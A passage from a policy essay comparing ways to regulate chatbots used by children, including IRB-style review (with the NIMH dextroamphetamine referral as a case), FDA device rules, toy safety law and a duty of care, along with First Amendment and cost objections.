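Nonprofit boards can be slow and inconsistent. In a study published in 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described how 43 Veterans Affairs sites reviewed the same observational study of primary care. One site exempted it from review, 10 used the quicker procedure, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286.

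Federal rules now generally require federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single review board. AI companies would need something similar, since a chatbot usually launches in every state at once. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, an August 2026 report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots.

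Boards also misapply the rules for children. Ernest Prentice, who chaired SACHRP, said in *Special committee looks at subject protections* that in his 20 years of experience, many IRBs "do not understand subpart D." He thought they wrongly blocked some trials and wrongly approved others. His impression fits the wide disagreement among the IRB chairs whom Shah and colleagues interviewed.

It is unclear how well IRBs protect people. GAO concluded in 2023 that federal agencies had not worked out how to measure the boards' effectiveness. Their long history is therefore evidence that such a system can operate, but weaker evidence that it prevents much harm.

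IRBs are poorly equipped to watch for harm after approval. SACHRP told HHS in 2004 that some institutions received more than 12,000 safety reports a year from multi-site drug trials, and that few contained enough information. A board that reviews chatbots before release should not also have to read incident reports from millions of users.

### A public agency

An agency doesn't need to please clients, and a legislature can give it the power to demand internal data and order recalls. But it needs a budget and specialists whom AI companies would also like to hire. California legislators removed a proposed board for children's AI products from AB 1064 when money was short.

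Companies can also influence which products an agency covers, and an exempt product avoids review entirely. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to write state safety rules in ways that would exempt some of their key products.

An agency would probably do best to write the tests, license the boards and recheck a sample of their decisions. Reviewing every homework app itself would leave it little time for the products most likely to hurt someone.

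### The dextroamphetamine case

In 2003, researchers at the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) wanted to study how a stimulant affects the brains of children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They planned to give each child a single 10-milligram dose of dextroamphetamine and scan the child's brain. The children would be between 9 and 18 years old (Federal Register, 2004). The study would include 14 healthy children, 14 with ADHD, and 12 pairs of twins in which only one twin had ADHD, so 26 of the 52 children had no medical reason to take the drug.

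The IRB's *Final Minutes* (2003) describe two arguments for calling the study minimal risk that would also tempt reviewers of chatbots. One member pointed out that many children already take stimulants, some after a mistaken diagnosis, but a mistaken prescription is a particularly poor standard for what is safe. Other members suggested explaining the uncertain risk of later drug abuse in the consent forms and then approving the study as minimal risk, but telling families about a risk doesn't reduce it.

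The motion to call the study minimal risk failed, 5 to 7. Because section 46.406 doesn't cover healthy children, the board could not approve the study as a minor increase over minimal risk either. It voted to send the study for special federal review under section 46.407, with 10 in favor and 2 abstaining. In the referral letter from NIMH (2004), the board's chair wrote that some members had compared the dose to contact sports or heavy caffeine use. Others feared that a child might conclude experimenting with drugs was safe, or that payments of up to $570 would sway families.

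Goldkind (2005) explains in *Ethical Issues in Pediatric Research* that federal panels draw on ethicists, physicians, lawyers, statisticians and patient advocates, and that members of the public can write in or speak. In September 2004, the FDA's ethics subcommittee judged the risk of a single-dose dextroamphetamine study to be only slightly greater than minimal. Its parent committee accepted the recommendation to let the study proceed but said that participants should not receive stimulants before enrolling, according to The Pink Sheet's *Dextroamphetamine Study Should Avoid Prior Stimulant Use, Pediatric Cmte. Says*. The docket for FDA's *Subpart D IRB Referral, Effects of a Single Dose of Dextroamphetamine* lists the commissioner's findings on January 28, 2005, almost 15 months after the IRB's vote.

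IRBs seldom use this route. FDA lists only five referrals that reached a public meeting, the first in 2004 and the last in 2017. The list leaves out studies that only OHRP reviewed. *Committee looking at 407 review process* (2003) describes requests for special review as extremely rare before 2000 and more common afterwards.

A fifteen-month review would be far too slow for individual versions of a chatbot. At the pace of OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o, the product would change about six times before the decision. A national panel would be more useful for questions that apply to every version, such as whether companies may test companion chatbots on children under 13 at all.

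Such a panel could also make companies more open. Under HHS's *Draft Guidance on Research Involving Children as Subjects and Not Otherwise Approvable*, issued in 2023, the FDA would post the documents behind a referral. If a sponsor insisted on withholding so much that the public couldn't properly review the study, the FDA might be unable to continue, in which case the study could not go ahead. An AI company seeking special permission would have to decide whether it wanted the permission enough to make its documents public.

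SACHRP also wanted every panel to include a member of the public who would speak for the children. For a companion chatbot, that person could be the parent of a teen who became dependent on one. A panel should probably also hear from teens who found one helpful.

### Three rival regimes

A legislature could instead extend one of three systems that already deal with dangerous products. The table compares them with the research rules.

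| Regime | Limit on risk | Who has to prove what | After release or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research rules | Minimal risk, unless the study may benefit the child enough or meets the conditions of another category | Researchers must show in advance that the study is acceptable | Boards recheck riskier studies and can stop them |
| Children's product safety law | Fixed limits for known hazards, such as lead | The company must show that it meets the limits; for other hazards, the government usually has to show the danger | Companies must report serious hazards, and the government can seek a recall |
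| FDA device regulation | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | The manufacturer, before sale, for most riskier devices | Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can order recalls |
| Duty of care | Whatever risk remains after reasonable precautions | Usually the injured family or a prosecutor, after something has gone wrong | Courts can award damages or order changes |

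#### Product safety law

A 2008 law generally requires companies that sell products designed mainly for children aged 12 and under to have them tested by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. One test checks that the parts a child can touch contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead. The company must test again after a material change to the product. If it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the commission within 24 hours.

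Toy safety testing is more consistent than IRB review, because two laboratories testing the same toy for lead should get nearly the same answer. But the tests cover only known hazards. A laboratory would check an AI teddy bear's paint, seams and battery, but no federal toy standard appears to cover what the bear says. The testing rule also wouldn't apply to a general chatbot, because its maker didn't design it mainly for children under 13.

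Laboratories could test conversations too. Common Sense Media's minimum for detecting clear crisis disclosures is already close to a laboratory standard. But a short laboratory test can't show whether using a companion chatbot for a year makes a child lonelier.

ITIF would rather have the AI industry write its own safety standards, as other industries have done. The main American toy standard, for example, was voluntary until Congress made it mandatory in 2008. A voluntary standard for chatbots could likewise be a good first draft of a law, but the worst companies could ignore it until it became law.

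#### FDA regulation of medical devices

Drug and device law puts more of the burden on the company. Goldkind traces the drug rules to disasters. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed many children, Congress required manufacturers to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects, Congress also required them to show that their drugs worked.

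Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended use, so a company can probably avoid medical device rules by selling a chatbot as a friend instead of a treatment, even if many depressed teens use it.

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorized any by then. In May 2026, *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) still described the FDA as considering how to oversee them. An advisory committee can recommend safeguards, but companies don't have to follow its advice.

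In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026), Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa want governments to treat public chatbots such as ChatGPT as high-risk, like medical devices, and to have scientists evaluate them before release. Their example is Ash, a therapy chatbot whose maker said it had tried the product with 50,000 users but had not run a randomized trial. That is many more people than most trials include, but without a comparison group, the test can't show whether the chatbot helped.

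Their proposal would close the loophole for products that companies sell as entertainment, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to support it. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health, most of them for adults. Few of the studies monitored harmful events systematically, and most of the plans for referring users in a crisis were underdeveloped. Bockting and colleagues mention a promising randomized trial in which clinicians checked every message for safety. A company can't assume that the same chatbot would be as safe if a million teens used it and nobody checked the messages.

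Device law also has a moving baseline, because many devices reach the market by being "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. But the FDA can approve planned changes to a device in advance, which suits AI better than anything in the research rules.

#### A duty of care

Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Judges sometimes explain this with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*). By this test, a company with 10 million young users would clearly be careless to skip a $1 million safeguard that prevents 50 severe injuries a year.

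The duty can cover dangers that no legislator has thought of, and it requires no permission before a launch. But like Adam's Law, it sets no limit on the risk that remains after reasonable precautions.

Families would also struggle to prove what caused the harm. In the earlier example, a chatbot raises the yearly rate of a severe harm from 10 to 11 in 100,000 teens, so it causes one in every 11 cases among its users. Courts normally ask whether the product more likely than not caused this particular injury, so on statistics alone, all 11 families would lose. Conversation records could help the one family whose child the chatbot harmed, but only after the injury.

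A company may also be unable to pay. Character.AI, which faced lawsuits over teen suicides, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), Disney was starting the bidding for a license to the company's technology at $20 million, so the product may remain in use after the company that families sued is gone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still wants Congress to impose a duty of care. It also wants each product's safety for minors evaluated and the results published, which would partly answer the objection that courts act too late. The group argues that such a law would probably have led OpenAI to find the missed crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is plausible, since outside testers found them with a few hundred prompts. But the law would also have to set a maximum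 acceptable miss rate.

### The free speech objection

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The majority held that video games are protected speech and that minors have First Amendment rights. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and the Court did not accept this as proof that the games caused harm. It also doubted that the state could restrict speech to minors merely because some parents might want it to.

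CCIA relied on this case in opposing AB 1064. It argued that children of all ages have a right to receive information, and that the bill interfered with it because of "evidence-free moral concerns." The bill did not include a review board, but the argument is even stronger against having one. Uncertainty about harm counts against the researcher in research, but it counted against the state in *Brown*. A rule that kept teens from using a chatbot until its maker proved the risk was minimal may well put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

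Advance approval could also violate the First Amendment. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to stop a film and carried the burden of proof. If courts treated a chatbot like a film, they would be unlikely to uphold a 15-month review.

Courts may not treat chatbot output as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that Character.AI's output was speech, and the parties later settled. What a rule restricts also matters. A ban on notifications at 10 p.m. or on storing a child's secrets mainly concerns how the product works, whereas a ban on claiming to have feelings concerns what it says. Rules that require testing and publication without blocking a release would be legally safer still, though companies could challenge them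 too.

Since the letter, tests have documented many bad responses, but there is still little evidence of how often these responses injure children. Requiring companies to collect that evidence would help a state defend stricter rules later if the harm turned out to be real.

### Cost, lost tools and unreviewed products

A review costs roughly the same however many children use the product. If it costs $500,000, a company with 10 million young users pays 5 cents per child, while one with 10,000 pays $50. Small companies might give up on products for minors, leaving the market to the companies that critics worry about most. Vague rules make this worse, because small companies can't afford many lawyers. CCIA complained that AB 1064 did not define a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment," and the term "minimal risk" is not much clearer.

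A regulator could borrow a compromise from toy law. Very small manufacturers can skip some outside laboratory tests, but their toys must still meet the same limits. The regulator could give small AI companies a free set of test conversations and exempt low-risk products from outside review, but it shouldn't exempt a companion chatbot just because the company is little known.

The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. ITIF notes that a shortage of mental health professionals affects more than 122 million Americans, and that a chatbot is available at hours when a lonely teen may have nobody else to talk to. It expects a vague duty of care to produce expensive, frivolous lawsuits. To avoid them, companies might stop their chatbots from discussing suicide, eating disorders or sexuality with minors. A gatekeeper would have a similar bias toward caution, because the news may cover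 a child harmed by a chatbot it approved, but nobody will ever identify a teen who would have gotten help from one it rejected.

Off-label prescribing shows how large the downside of too much caution can be. Goldkind reports that 75% to 80% of the drugs doctors prescribed for children had not been rigorously tested in them.

Bockting and colleagues also take the lost benefits seriously, and call for public investment in safer mental health chatbots as well as evaluation of existing ones. That is a better answer than denying that anyone would lose out. But the shortage of therapists is an argument only for products that help.

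Teens who lose access to one chatbot may also switch to a worse one. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 40 in a million users a year, and a regulator bars minors from using it. Some of those minors switch to an unreviewed chatbot that harms 120 in a million, and the rest stop using chatbots. The restriction reduces harm only if fewer than a third of the minors switch. No regulator can review a chatbot that a teen runs on her own computer from freely available model files, so some teens will always be able to use an unreviewed chatbot.

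Both sides use this argument. ITIF points out that children often get around bans. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teens may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards if only the large companies behave well, and concludes that voluntary commitments aren't enough. Both points are reasonable, and together they favor rules that cover every company but usually require a company to fix a dangerous feature rather than withdraw the whole product.

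### What another regime could borrow

Component analysis would fit easily into a duty of care. In many American courts, a family suing over a product's design has to show that the company could have used a reasonable alternative. The math app without its needy friend persona is such an alternative. If the law made companies list each risky feature and say how it benefits the child, a family's lawyer could use that list to compare the product with and without the feature, and some companies would remove the feature before anyone sued.

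A testing law could borrow the idea of a ceiling on risk. ITIF praises Utah's HB 452 for its standard that a mental health chatbot's output should pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Like the minimal risk standard, this compares an unfamiliar risk with a familiar one. It also needs a benefit test, because a chatbot that was as risky as therapy but much less helpful would be a worse choice. For crisis referrals, a numerical threshold would be easier to enforce than a comparison with therapy.

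Any of the three regimes could improve monitoring after release. Bockting and colleagues propose a public register where health professionals, users and families can report harm from chatbots, as they can for drugs. According to ITIF, California's SB 243, an earlier law on companion chatbots, already requires companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. An estimate of how many referrals companies missed would be more useful.

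Legislators could also reward companies for studying children. Under a 1997 law, a drug company that completes the pediatric studies the FDA asks for can get six more months of protection from competitors. A later law required public summaries of such studies whether or not the results were favorable. Goldkind reports that by 2005, about 100 products had new labeling based on pediatric studies. An AI company that ran independent trials with minors and published all the results could get some protection from punitive damages. It should still have to compensate any child it injures.

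The power to block a release in advance is the hardest part of the IRB model to adopt, because it raises the most serious constitutional problems and does the most harm when reviewers are wrong. A legislature could limit it to a hold of perhaps 30 days when a product fails a published safety test, after which the regulator would have to persuade a judge to extend it. This is much weaker than an IRB's veto, but it would give the company time to fix the product before any child used it.
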